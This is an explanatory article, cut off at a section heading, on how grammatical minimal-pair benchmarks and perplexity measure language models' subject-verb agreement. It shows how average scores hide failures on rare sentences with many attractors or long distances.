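# Whether grammatical tests of language models can tell long-range generalisation from good average performance

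## What grammatical tests of language models measure

A language model assigns a probability to each word that could come next in a text, and so to whole sentences. Grammatical tests compare the probabilities that a model assigns to two sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". The model gets the pair right if it assigns the higher probability to the acceptable sentence. Researchers test the model on thousands of pairs and report the share it gets right. A high share can mean that the model applies a rule of grammar however far apart the related words are, or only that it gets short, easy sentences right.

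### Probability and perplexity

Models learn their probabilities from raw text. Millière (2024) describes the procedure in *Language Models as Models of Language*. The model predicts the next word of a passage, the training program compares the prediction with the word that in fact follows, and it then adjusts the model's internal parameters so that the error would be smaller if the same context came up again. Nobody has to label subjects or verbs. (Strictly speaking, the units are tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words. GPT-3, a model from 2020, splits "linguistics" into three.)

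The probability of a sentence is the probability of its first word, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. The product soon becomes tiny, so researchers add logarithms instead:

log P(sentence) = log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ | w₁) + … + log p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The usual overall measure of a model is its perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability per word on text held back from training:

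perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × log P(text) )

Lower perplexity is better. If a model gives the four words of a text the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, its uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among four equally likely words each time. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, retrained older neural models on larger and larger samples of Wikipedia, and average perplexity fell from 595 at 125,000 words of training text to 53 at 64 million.

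Perplexity is a poor measure of grammatical ability in particular. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, point out that common word combinations, meaning, context and syntax can all improve it. Most sentences are grammatically simple, and nearby words are usually enough to predict the next one. In a text of 1,000 words, halving the probability of one difficult verb raises perplexity by only about 0.07%.

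### Agreement and attractors

Researchers have tested subject-verb agreement more than any other grammatical phenomenon. In English, the form of a present-tense verb depends on whether its subject is singular (the key *is*) or plural (the keys *are*). Choosing the right form is trivial when the subject and verb are next to each other. But in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the noun nearest the verb is the singular "cabinet", so a system that matched the verb to the nearest noun would produce "is".

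Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) use this example in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*. They call a noun an agreement attractor if it stands between the subject and the verb and has the opposite number from the subject, as "cabinet" does. An intervening noun with the same number as the subject is not an attractor, because matching the verb to it still gives the right form.

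A verb can also be any number of words away from the noun it agrees with. In "The building on the far right that's quite old and run down is ...", ten words separate them. An n-gram model, which predicts each word from a fixed number of preceding words, therefore cannot capture the rule in general. The verb agrees with the head of the subject phrase, which can be found from the structure of the sentence but not by counting words. For this reason, linguists treat agreement as evidence of hierarchical structure, and a model that has learned agreement at all lengths would have learned something like that structure.

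### One test, step by step

The tester begins with a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, only one of which is acceptable. An example is "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and the same sentence with "is" instead of "are". The tester can then obtain probabilities in two main ways.

One way to score a test item is to score only the critical word. The model receives "The keys to the cabinet", and the tester compares the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. If these are 0.05 and 0.03 (invented figures), the model gets the item right, even though it gave most of the probability to other continuations. The alternative is to score the whole sentence, by adding up the log probabilities of all the words in each version and comparing the totals. Either way, the item counts as 1 or 0, and average accuracy is the share of pairs the model gets right.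 Many papers also report the margin, the difference between the two log probabilities, which shows how strongly the model favoured one version. Accuracy omits this, because a correct pair counts the same whether the grammatical version was slightly more probable or a thousand times more probable.

Scoring a single word isolates the choice being tested, but it works only if the error lies in one word and the preceding words are enough to detect it. Marvin and Linzen give a counterexample: "No students have ever lived here" is grammatical, but "Most students have ever lived here" is not, because "ever" needs a negative context. The sentences differ only in their first word, where neither yet contains an error. Marvin and Linzen therefore compared whole sentences, as do most later test suites.

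A whole-sentence score also depends on words other than the one being tested. Warstadt and colleagues use the example "The cats are numerous". Suppose that after "The cats" a model wrongly gives "is" a probability of 0.03 and "are" 0.02, but that "numerous" has probability 0.001 after "are" and 0.0001 after "is". The correct sentence is then more than six times as probable as the incorrect one, so the test marks the model correct on agreement even though it preferred the wrong verb. Later words can also overturn a correct preference, as they often did for Transformer-XL, a 2019 model. The methods gave similar results when averaged over many phenomena, but this is weaker evidence that they agree on any single phenomenon. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad survey of model abilities, instead compares log probability per token, which corrects for sentences that split into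 different numbers of tokens.

Why compare only within a pair? Because probability is not grammaticality. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, found that GPT-2, a model of 2019, gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge". People on Earth seldom have occasion to mention several moons. Their analysis treats the probability of a string *s* as a sum over the messages *m* that a speaker might intend and over whether the speaker expresses the message grammatically (*g* = 1) or makes an error (*g* = 0):

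P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

Let P(m) be the probability of the message, ε the small chance of an error, and K the number of different possible errors. The grammatical sentence then has a probability of about P(m) × (1 − ε), and a version with one particular error has a probability of about P(m) × ε(1 − ε)/K. Dividing the first by the second gives K/ε, which doesn't depend on how probable the message is.

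This answers an objection from Evelina Leivada and colleagues, who argued that people can judge a sentence without comparing it to another, and that if probability reflected grammar, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Hu and colleagues' analysis gives no reason to expect such a threshold, because a grammatical sentence with an unlikely message can have a low probability. They tested this prediction on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, and it held. But comparing two sentences cancels out the effect of the message only to the extent that the pair is well matched. "Cordelia went to the store herself" may get a lower probability than "He went to the store herself" simply because "Cordelia" is a rare name.

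### From Wikipedia sentences to 101 languages

The 2016 study used about 1.35 million sentences from Wikipedia, each with a present-tense verb. Linzen and colleagues tested LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a sentence word by word and which transformers have since replaced. A network trained specifically to predict whether the verb was singular or plural was wrong in 0.83% of cases. A language model trained only to predict the next word was wrong in about 7%, and did far worse when several attractors came between the subject and the verb.

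In natural sentences, hard cases are rare, the software that finds subjects and verbs makes more mistakes on them, and a model may be able to find the answer from meaning instead of grammar. Marvin and Linzen therefore generated about 350,000 sentence pairs in 2018 from templates, which are patterns with slots for words. For example, *the* + {author, pilot, …} + {laughs, smiles, …} produces "The author laughs", and changing the verb form produces its ungrammatical partner, "The author laugh". The pairs covered agreement, reflexive pronouns such as "himself", and words like "ever" that need a negative context.

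BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, extended the method to much of English grammar. It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs in 12 categories, with a vocabulary of over 3,000 items. Twenty people judged five pairs from each set. Their majority choice matched the intended answer on 96.4% of pairs, and their individual judgements matched it 88.6% of the time. In 2019, GPT-2 scored 81.5%, an LSTM 69.8% and a 5-gram model 61.2%. Guessing would score 50%. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP's templates for producing implausible sentences with little structural variety. The lack of variety is the more serious problem, because 1,000 pairs from one template are more like repeats of one test than 1,000 separate tests, whereas implausibility affects both sentences in a pair.

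Researchers have since built similar suites for other languages. *BLiMP-RO* (2026), which presents a Romanian suite, lists others for Chinese, Russian, Dutch, Turkish and Irish. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) covers the most languages, with 128,321 pairs in 101 languages, all testing agreement between a subject and a verb or participle. A program creates the pairs by taking grammatically annotated sentences, finding the subject and verb, and swapping in a verb form of the wrong number, person or gender. It first checks that the language requires agreement there. In Turkish, for instance, a plural subject may take a singular verb, so swapping a plural verb for a singular one would produce no error. The program keeps at most 100 pairs for each type of agreement and samples them so that rare distances and attractors appear more often than they do in ordinary text.

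When models are scored by sentence probability, their accuracy on BLiMP has hardly changed since GPT-2. White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, tested seven open models on the original pairs and found accuracies between 78.4% (Gemma 4 31B) and 81.9% (Mistral 7B), with Llama 3.1 70B at 80.1%. The largest commercial systems, which testers usually ask to choose a sentence, score much higher, so the flat scores are weak evidence that models have learned no more grammar since GPT-2. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, report that GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash agreed with the majority of human judges on 93.7% to 95.3% of 348 BLiMP pairs, compared with 93.4% for panels of five people.

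A score of 100% is not a natural ceiling either. For 19 of those 348 pairs, at most half of the judges chose the sentence that BLiMP marks as acceptable. For example, they split evenly between "James is pleasant to flee from" (the intended answer) and "James is apt to flee from".

Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B both average 90.2% on MultiBLiMP, which tests agreement. They score 99.0% and 98.6% in English, but only 81.1% and 78.3% in the languages with the least text on the web. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026), a study of multilingual training, calls the suite "fairly simple" and notes that models with only 125 million parameters, each trained on one language, average 95.8% across European languages. Agreement is also among the easier parts of grammar. *BLiMPPI* (2026) tests words like "ever" and "any" in many languages. In Greek, the same six models average 98.6% on MultiBLiMP but 87.5%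 on BLiMPPI.

BLiMP's sentences average fewer than ten tokens, which may be the most important fact about it for judging long-range grammar. Even a score of 100% would not show how a model handles sentences in which twenty words separate the subject from its verb.

### Competence, performance and two meanings of generalisation

Linguists distinguish competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge under limits such as memory and attention. Someone who says "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" and immediately notices the mistake has made an error of performance but still knows the agreement rule. Linguists cannot observe competence directly, so they infer it from judgements about which sentences are acceptable, and those judgements are themselves performance. People disagreed with BLiMP's answers in 11.4% of their judgements, but that figure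 does not measure gaps in their knowledge of English grammar.

Critics have used the distinction between competence and performance to dismiss language models as mere records of how people use language. Millière argues that this may be premature, and that carefully controlled experiments can provide evidence about competence. Still, a test score measures performance, and inferring knowledge of a rule from it needs an argument. Warstadt and colleagues warn against taking a good result on one phenomenon as proof of human-like knowledge. In their example, "Brett knew what many waiters find" is acceptable, but "Brett knew that many waiters find" is not, because "find" lacks an object. If "find" has an object, "that" is correct and "what" is not. The models of 2019 succeeded where "that" was correct and failed where "what" was. The pattern persists in seven recent models, which average 96.0% when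 "that" is correct and 24.7% when "what" is, on pairs that White and Arase rebuilt with common words. A simple preference for "that" would produce much the same figures, but anyone who saw only the 96.0% would credit the models with knowing a rule.

The claim that a model shows "genuine long-range generalisation" can be behavioural or mechanistic. The behavioural claim is that accuracy stays level at every distance between the related words, including distances that were rare in training or absent from it. The mechanistic claim is that a single rule-like procedure inside the model produces the answers, for instance by finding the head of the subject, keeping track of its number and applying it at the verb. Either can be true without the other. Several separate heuristics might together cover every distance that anyone has tested. A model with a rule-like procedure might still fail on long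 sentences because the stored information about number degrades before the verb.

Behavioural evidence consists of accuracy measured at each distance, with other sources of difficulty held constant. The 2016 study is an early example. In sentences with no noun between subject and verb, the number-prediction network's error rate barely rose as the distance grew to 15 words, although most training sentences had a distance of 0 or 1. This is behavioural generalisation up to 15 words, but it does not show how the network chose the verb's number. The subject of such a sentence is also the last noun before the verb, so a network that always matched the verb to the last noun it had read would produce the same result.

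Establishing the mechanistic claim requires studying a model's internal activity. Probing studies try to read grammatical information from that activity. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, probed 25 models and found that grammatical and ungrammatical sentences separate clearly. A model may not use the information that a probe finds, so interventional studies alter the internal activity and measure how the answers change. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, identified the 1% of a model's units that respond most to the grammatical contrast in each BLiMP set. Switching these units off lowered accuracy by an average of 7.6 points across seven models, compared with 1.7 for randomly chosen units. Different kinds of agreement also relied on overlapping units, which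 suggests a shared mechanism. But most of this evidence comes from BLiMP's short sentences, so it does not establish whether models use the same units for agreement across twenty words.

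## What an average score hides about rare, long dependencies

An average score depends on how often a model errs on each kind of sentence and on how many sentences of each kind the test contains. Suppose that the test items fall into conditions, such as sentences with no attractor, sentences with one, and so on. Let wₖ be the share of items in condition k and eₖ the model's error rate in that condition. The average error rate is then a weighted sum:

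E = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₘeₘ = Σ wₖeₖ

A condition can't add more to the average error than its weight, which is its share of the test items. If 0.25% of the items have three or more attractors, a model that gets all of them wrong has an average error only 0.25 percentage points higher than if it had got them all right. An average error of E guarantees only that the error in condition k, with weight wₖ, is at most E/wₖ. With an average error of 0.83% and a weight of 0.25%, that limit is above 100%, so the average doesn't rule out the model getting every item in the condition wrong. To guarantee fewer than 10% errors in that condition, the average error would have to be below 0.025%.

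### Errors by number of attractors

These weights are realistic. Linzen (2018), in *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?*, reports that 95% of subject-verb dependencies in English Wikipedia have no attractor and only 0.25% have three or more, which leaves 4.75% with one or two.

The 2016 number-prediction network of Linzen and colleagues had an average error of 0.83%, but its error rate rose gradually with the number of attractors in the sentence, reaching 17.6% at four. They also trained two networks that saw only the nouns of each sentence, in their original order, without the verbs or words like "of" and "that", which show how a sentence is built. The network that saw only common nouns had an average error of 4.2%, and the one that also saw pronouns and names had an average error of 4.5%. With four attractors, the noun-only error rate reached 84%, far worse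 than guessing. The full network was about 3.5 points better on average than the networks that could not see sentence structure, but up to 66 points better on sentences with four attractors.

The noun-only networks did well on average because most agreement in ordinary text is easy. The preceding nouns alone were enough to predict whether about 95% of the verbs in the test were singular or plural.

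An average can even rank systems in the wrong order. The small language model from the same study, trained only to predict the next word, had an average error of 6.78%, worse than the noun-only networks. It did slightly better than they did on sentences with attractors, though it still got more than half of the four-attractor sentences wrong. Linzen and colleagues also tested a much larger model from Google, with about a billion parameters and very good perplexity for its time. They drew 500 sentences for each number of attractors, so rare cases counted as much as common ones. With one attractor, the Google model got 28.5% of sentences wrong, compared with 32.6% for the small model on the same sentences. With four attractors, the Google model did worse than a system that always guessed "singular".

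Those results are for LSTMs, and later networks did much better. But sentences with attractors are still harder for at least some recent transformers. Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, tested two Qwen3-VL models, which accept both images and text, on sentences with zero to three attractors. Accuracy fell as the number of attractors rose, both for familiar nouns and for invented nouns that the researchers had taught the models. It stayed above chance even with three attractors. Each added attractor also moved the verb further from its subject, so we can't tell from this test how much of the drop came from the attractors themselves and how much from the distance.

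### Two models with nearly the same average

Consider two invented models, A and B, tested on sentences with the Wikipedia weights. They differ only on the rarest sentences.

| Condition | Share of items | Errors, model A | Errors, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attractor | 95% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| One or two attractors | 4.75% | 5% | 5% |
| Three or more attractors | 0.25% | 15% | 50% |
| **Average** | | **0.75%** | **0.84%** |

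Model A's average error rate is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.0475 × 5 + 0.0025 × 15 = 0.75%. For model B, the last term is 0.0025 × 50, which brings the total to 0.84%. Model B performs at chance on the hardest sentences, but its average error rate is only 0.09 percentage points higher.

A test of ordinary size would not reliably detect that gap. The standard error of a score, which measures how much the score would vary between random samples, is √(E(1 − E)/n) for n sentences. With 10,000 sentences, it is about 0.09 points for either model, which is about the size of the gap. If each model were tested on its own random sample, each sample would need about 82,000 sentences for the gap to reach two standard errors of the difference.

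Yet 10,000 sentences are enough if the tester scores the conditions separately. About 25 of them have three or more attractors, and on average model A would miss about four of these and model B twelve or thirteen, a difference of nearly three standard errors. A tester who chose hard sentences on purpose would need even fewer sentences.

A small improvement on easy sentences can also outweigh a large failure on hard ones. If model B's error rate without attractors fell from 0.5% to 0.4%, its average error would be 0.74%, lower than model A's. Anyone choosing by average error would then pick model B, even though it performs at chance on long, difficult sentences.

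### The weights in a test suite

Researchers who generate their own sentences can choose how much each condition counts towards the average. Studdiford and Misra used 700 pairs for each number of attractors, so sentences with three attractors made up a quarter of their test. If the three conditions in the example above had equal weight, model A would average 6.8% errors and model B 18.5%, and the two would no longer look equal.

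A test suite's average score depends on choices that have little to do with the models, such as how to weight each construction. Marvin and Linzen had 280 sentence pairs for simple agreement ("The author laughs") and 44,800 for agreement across an object relative clause ("The farmer that the parents love swims"), because the longer template has more slots to fill. Their LSTM language model got 94% of the simple pairs right and 50% of the relative-clause pairs. Across all ten agreement constructions, its accuracy is 71% if each construction counts equally and 63% if each pair does.

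Averages can mislead within a single construction too. The 50% for object relative clauses looks like guessing, but it averages over four kinds of sentence, because the main subject ("farmer") and the subject of the relative clause ("parents") can each be singular or plural. Marvin and Linzen reported the four combinations separately for sentences about people that included the word "that". The table below gives results for the LSTM, for a second LSTM that had also learned to label words with their grammatical roles, and for people recruited online. The last column shows the score from always choosing the singular verb.

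| Main subject, embedded subject | LSTM | LSTM with grammatical labels | People | Always singular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, singular | 83% | 77% | 96% | 100% |
| Singular, plural | 51% | 30% | 90% | 100% |
| Plural, singular | 18% | 53% | 77% | 0% |
| Plural, plural | 50% | 73% | 80% | 0% |
| **Average** | **50.5%** | **58.3%** | **85.8%** | **50%** |
| **Worst condition** | **18%** | **30%** | **77%** | **0%** |
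| **All four right, if errors are independent** | **4%** | **9%** | **53%** | **0%** |

The LSTM's average of 50.5% is almost what random guessing would give, but its errors were systematic. It was right 33 points more often when the correct verb was singular, and 32 points more often when the two nouns had the same number. Marvin and Linzen identified both tendencies, a default preference for singular verbs and a tendency to make the verb agree with the embedded noun. Together the two account for all four of the LSTM's scores. Starting from the average and adding or subtracting half of each difference gives 83, 51, 18 and 50.

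The second LSTM's average accuracy is nearly 8 points higher than the first's, but its accuracy with a singular main subject and a plural embedded subject is 30%, down from 51%. The second LSTM lacks the first's preference for singular verbs, which had produced correct answers in that condition, and the embedded noun influences its choice of verb as strongly as before.

### Other ways to score

Reporting accuracy for every condition loses the least information. Its main drawback is that it needs a lot of data. Linzen and colleagues kept 90% of their 1.35 million sentences for testing so that the less common constructions would be well represented. The tester must also decide in advance which conditions matter, and each condition's score is itself an average. Among sentences with exactly one attractor and no other intervening noun, the number-prediction network's error rate was 3.2% when there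 was no relative clause, 9.9% when a word such as "that" introduced a relative clause, and 25% when the relative clause had no such word, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are also run-of-the-mill". A report of errors by number of attractors would combine all three figures.

Accuracy in the worst condition is a single number that doesn't depend on how the conditions are weighted. For the three sets of results in the table it is 18%, 30% and 77%, which separates the models from people more clearly than the averages do. But the lowest of many noisy scores tends to be too low. If a model were truly 90% accurate in each of 20 conditions, with 50 items in each, its worst score would average about 81% by chance alone. A low score in the worst condition should therefore be checked by testing that condition again on new items.

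A slope measures how fast accuracy falls with distance or with the number of attractors, so it comes close to measuring whether a model applies a rule at any distance. Across the three conditions in the invented example, accuracy falls by an average of 7 points per step for model A and 25 for model B. But a slope is meaningless without the level of accuracy. Marvin and Linzen's 5-gram model scored about 50% on nearly every long dependency they tested, so its slope was close to zero, as a perfect model's would be. A straight line can also hide a sudden drop in accuracy after a certain length. The slope can also depend on how common each condition is in the sample. If the tester fits the line to a random sample of sentences, 95% of which have no attractor, the slopes become 5 and 8 points, and most of the difference between the models disappears.

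A joint criterion gives credit only when several inequalities hold at once. In the simplest case, the model must give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", and "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The key to the cabinet". A model that always gives "is" the higher probability gets half of the separate comparisons right but never passes the joint test. Marvin and Linzen did not score their models this way, but their figures put an upper limit on the joint score. If an item counts as correct only when the model gets the verb right for all four combinations of singular and plural nouns, the joint score can't be higher than the score in the worst condition, so the first LSTM could get at most 18%. If its errors in the four conditions were independent, it would get 0.83 × 0.51 × 0.18 × 0.50, or about 4%, compared with 6% for tossing a coin for each comparison.

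A joint criterion, which requires every comparison in an item to be correct, is harder to meet when items contain more comparisons. A model that gets 98% of comparisons right and makes independent errors passes 92% of items with four comparisons but only 67% of items with twenty. Joint scores should therefore be compared with a baseline scored the same way, such as the 53% that people would get on the four-part test if their errors were independent.

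Separate scores also help with other kinds of difficulty. When White and Arase replaced common words in BLiMP's sentences with very rare ones, the average accuracy of their seven models fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 points. The median change was a gain of 0.4 points in morphology, the part of the suite that includes agreement, but a loss of 2.7 points in syntax and 2.8 in semantics. *Collocational bootstrapping* (2026), a study of how networks learn agreement, reports four test conditions separately. In the easiest condition, accuracy was close to 100% whatever the training data. When the cues to number conflicted, accuracy was poor after training on some datasets but approached 100% after training on others. Testing only the easiest condition would have hidden this effect of the training data.

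### Agreement errors during training

Averages can also give a false picture of how a model learns. In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett (2025) followed transformers with 14 million to 410 million parameters through training. The models came from the PolyPythia collection, which has ten versions of each model, trained from different random seeds. The test sentences had either no noun between subject and verb ("The athlete knows") or one noun in a prepositional phrase ("The athlete near the bikes knows"), with every combination of singular and plural.

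Average accuracy changed little at first and then rose, quickly in the larger models and more gradually in the smaller ones, but accuracy in the separate conditions moved in different directions. For the verb "be", the models at first almost always preferred "is", the more frequent form, so they were nearly always right with singular subjects and nearly always wrong with plural ones. Between about steps 128 and 512, they began to match the verb to the noun just before it. Accuracy rose sharply for plural subjects, except where a singular attractor came before the verb, and fell sharply for singular subjects with a plural attractor. Accuracy then improved in every condition.

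A simplified version of this sequence shows why the average is misleading. Of six conditions, two have no noun between the subject and the verb, and four have one. A model that always chooses "is" is right in three conditions, so its average is 50%. If it switches to matching the verb to the nearest noun, it is right in four and its average is 67%. If it then learns the agreement rule, it is right in all six and its average is 100%. The average rises at each step, but accuracy on "The athlete near the bikes is" falls from 100% to 0% before returning to 100%.

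For other verbs, the plural form ("know") is more frequent, and the same sequence occurred with singular and plural reversed. Michaelov and Arnett describe their analysis as exploratory. It covers one grammatical rule in English and only attractors in prepositional phrases, so the stages may differ elsewhere. Still, it means that average accuracy can rise during training while a model gets much worse at sentences with attractors.

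### Perplexity as an average

Perplexity has the same weakness, because its logarithm is also a weighted sum. If the words of a text fall into groups, and Lₖ is the average negative log probability of the words in group k, then

log perplexity = Σ wₖLₖ

Verbs whose form depends on a distant subject are a tiny group, so they have very little weight in the total.

In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved a result of this kind for transformers on a copying task, in which the model must reproduce a string of 0s and 1s. Suppose a model copies one particular string correctly at every length, always giving the right bit a probability of at least 1 − γ. Then for every sufficiently long version of that string, there is a second string that the model copies wrongly, even though its log perplexity on the second string is below −log(1 − γ)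 plus an arbitrarily small amount. If the model gives every correct bit in the first string a probability of 1, its log perplexity on the wrongly copied strings approaches zero, the best possible value.

The proof flips a single bit of the first string. An earlier theorem about transformers states that two inputs of equal length with the same last symbol produce almost the same output probabilities if they differ in a small enough fraction of positions. One bit is a very small fraction of a very long string, so the model still reproduces the original string and gets one bit wrong. The penalty for that bit may be large, but it has a fixed upper limit, and perplexity divides it by the length of the string. For example, if a model copies a string of 1,000 bits and gives the correct bit a probability of 0.999 everywhere except at the flipped position, where it gives 0.001, its perplexity is 1.008.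 Without the mistake, its perplexity would be 1.001, and a model that guessed every bit would have a perplexity of 2.

The theorem applies to transformers with "compact" position embeddings, a condition most current methods of representing word order meet. It shows that such failures must exist but not how common they are. Although the theorem is about copying bits, the arithmetic of the last step applies to any text.

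Veličković and colleagues found a second problem, which has nothing to do with averaging over many words. Perplexity also depends on confidence. Suppose that a model makes binary choices, is right a fraction *a* of the time, and always gives its preferred answer a probability of 1 − γ. Then

log perplexity = −a log(1 − γ) − (1 − a) log γ

A model that is right 90% of the time and gives its answers a probability of 0.6 has a log perplexity of 0.551. A model that is right 94% of the time and gives its answers a probability of 0.9999 has a log perplexity of 0.553. The second model is more accurate, but its perplexity is slightly worse because each confident mistake raises it sharply. Accuracy on minimal pairs avoids this problem because it depends only on which sentence the model gives the higher probability.

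Researchers trained a transformer on strings of up to 16 bits to determine whether the number of 1s was odd or even. They saved the model every 100 training steps and tested each saved version. On new strings of the same lengths as the training data, lower perplexity went with higher accuracy (a correlation of −0.94). On 128-bit strings the correlation was positive, and the most accurate version had one of the worst perplexities. So even when perplexity is a good guide to performance on data like the training data, it can fail at unfamiliar lengths.

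### Perplexity in long contexts

Developers have often used perplexity to show that a model can handle very long texts. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?*, compared three models built for inputs of 100,000 tokens or more. They measured perplexity on 76,000-token passages from books. They also gave each model 3,200 lines that paired people's names with the names of their cats, and asked for the name of one person's cat. YaRN, the model with the best perplexity (6.5), gave the right name 6.5% of the time. LongLoRA, which had a worse perplexity of 7.4, gave the right name 48.5% of the time.

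They then tested LLaMA 2 on the same books, letting it see only the previous 4,000 or so tokens at each point. Its perplexity was 6.9, lower than LongLoRA's. A model can therefore achieve low perplexity on a long text using only nearby words. The comparison involves only a few models, which also differ in training and design, so it is weak evidence that perplexity and long-context ability are unrelated in general.

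*A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists two other studies that found no correlation between perplexity and scores on long-context tasks across different models. It also describes an experiment in which Lu and colleagues did find one, after extending the context of a single model, LLaMA 2 7B, in several different ways. The resulting models' perplexities on long government reports were closely related to their scores on long-context tasks.

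The weighted sum may explain how both results can be true. When models come from different developers, most of the difference in their perplexities comes from the many words that are predictable from nearby text. Models that share a starting point probably predict those words about equally well, so the remaining difference is on words that depend on distant text, which is what tests of long-context ability measure.

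### LongPPL

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, proposed a more direct solution, which is to compute perplexity only on words that depend on distant text. In a collection of government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens depended on it strongly. Their measure, LongPPL, uses a second language model, the evaluator, to find those tokens. The evaluator computes the probability of each token twice, once from all the preceding text and once from only the last K tokens (4,096 in the main experiments). The difference is the token's long-short difference:

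LSD(xᵢ) = log p(xᵢ | all preceding tokens) − log p(xᵢ | last K tokens)

LongPPL keeps a token if it passes two tests. Its long-short difference must be above 2, so the distant text makes the token more than seven times as probable. Its log probability given the full text must also be above −2 (a probability of about 0.135), which removes tokens that are hard to predict even with all the text available. LongPPL is the tested model's perplexity on the remaining tokens, so every other token has a weight of zero in the weighted sum.

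To check the selection, Fang and colleagues used a retrieval task called LongEval, where they knew which tokens contained the answer. The two selection tests together identified the answer tokens with 98.2% accuracy. They then computed LongPPL and ordinary perplexity for a range of models on 50 government reports and compared both with the models' scores on three long-context benchmarks. A perfect measure would have a correlation of −1 with the scores.

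| Benchmark | Ordinary perplexity | LongPPL |
|---|---|---|
| LongBench | −0.11 | −0.96 |
| LongEval | 0.31 | −0.86 |
| RULER | 0.33 | −0.84 |

This supports the view that perplexity fails on long texts mainly because it averages over the wrong words. Veličković and colleagues agree that LongPPL may avoid this problem, since it uses far fewer tokens, but it is still a perplexity and still penalises confident mistakes heavily.

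LongPPL needs an evaluator that is good at using long contexts, although a model with 8 billion parameters was good enough. When each model served as its own evaluator, LongPPL no longer separated strong models from weak ones. If the evaluator misses a connection between two distant words, the second word is left out of the score, so LongPPL cannot reveal a failure that the evaluator shares. LongPPL is also no improvement on ordinary perplexity for short texts. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compares measures for ranking different styles of step-by-step reasoning, all of them short. Two versions of LongPPL had rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity.

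LongPPL's main limitation for testing agreement is its scale. Twenty words is a long distance between a subject and its verb, but both fit easily within the last 4,096 tokens. The long-short difference for such a verb would be close to zero, so LongPPL would leave it out. A tester could set K to a few words, but this would also select many words that depend on the sentence's topic rather than its grammar. Minimal pairs isolate the grammatical choice much more precisely, provided the tester scores them by distance.

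### The same weights in training

Language models learn by minimising the same kind of average, so rare dependencies have little influence on what they learn. Veličković and colleagues proved this for their copying task. As the model gets closer to copying the first string perfectly, the training signal from the string with the flipped bit shrinks towards zero, even though the model still gets that string wrong.

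Giving more weight during training to tokens that depend on distant text can help a model handle long contexts. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 2 7B on books this way, and after 100 steps it scored 46% on LongEval, compared with 24% after ordinary fine-tuning. When they trained it on scientific papers, the gain was at most 2 points.

Linzen and colleagues had tried something similar in 2016. They trained their number-prediction network only on sentences with at least one noun between the subject and the verb. Errors fell from 4.1% to 3.0% on sentences with one attractor, and fell slightly on sentences with more. But the same change slightly increased errors when the network had to judge whether whole sentences were grammatical. Even where it helped, the network improved little on sentences harder than those it had trained on.

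## Distance, interference and depth as separate kinds of difficulty

A verb can be hard to match to its subject for three different reasons. Many words may separate the two, one of those words may be a noun of the opposite number, or another clause, with its own subject and verb, may interrupt the sentence. Tests of "long-range" agreement often raise all three together, because a longer phrase has more room for nouns and clauses. But a tester can raise each one while holding the others constant:

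| Version | Sentence | Words between subject and verb | Nouns of opposite number | Nested clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The author near the very old pilot laughs | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| More distance | The author near the very old and extremely tired pilot laughs | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| More interference | The author near the very old pilots laughs | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| More depth | The author that the old pilot likes laughs | 5 | 0 | 1 |

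The correct main verb is always "laughs". With more distance, a model must retain the information that "author" is singular for eight words instead of five. With more interference, a plural noun comes right before the verb. With more depth, a model must first choose the form of "likes" and then go back to "author" to choose the form of "laughs".

The test with zero to three attractors by Studdiford and Misra raised two of these variables together, because each attractor's phrase added three words. Suppose that accuracy falls by *a* points for each extra word and by *b* points for each attractor. The test measures only the total:

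drop per phrase = 3a + b

A drop of 6 points fits equally well with a model that loses 2 points per word regardless of attractors and one that loses 6 points per attractor regardless of distance. If 20 more words without nouns came before the verb, the first model would lose another 40 points and the second would lose none.

The agreement test in *Learning from Context* (2026) varies distance separately from whether the intervening nouns are singular or plural. It tests diffusion models, which recover text from a corrupted version, by changing only the subject's number and checking whether the predicted verb changes too. One model's success generally fell with distance, and the other model's verb almost never agreed with the subject in both versions. But an intervening noun that matches the subject's number in one version differs from it in the other, where it acts as an attractor. A model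 that must get both versions right therefore always faces interference, and the drop with distance may not occur in sentences without attractors.

### Distance without intervening nouns

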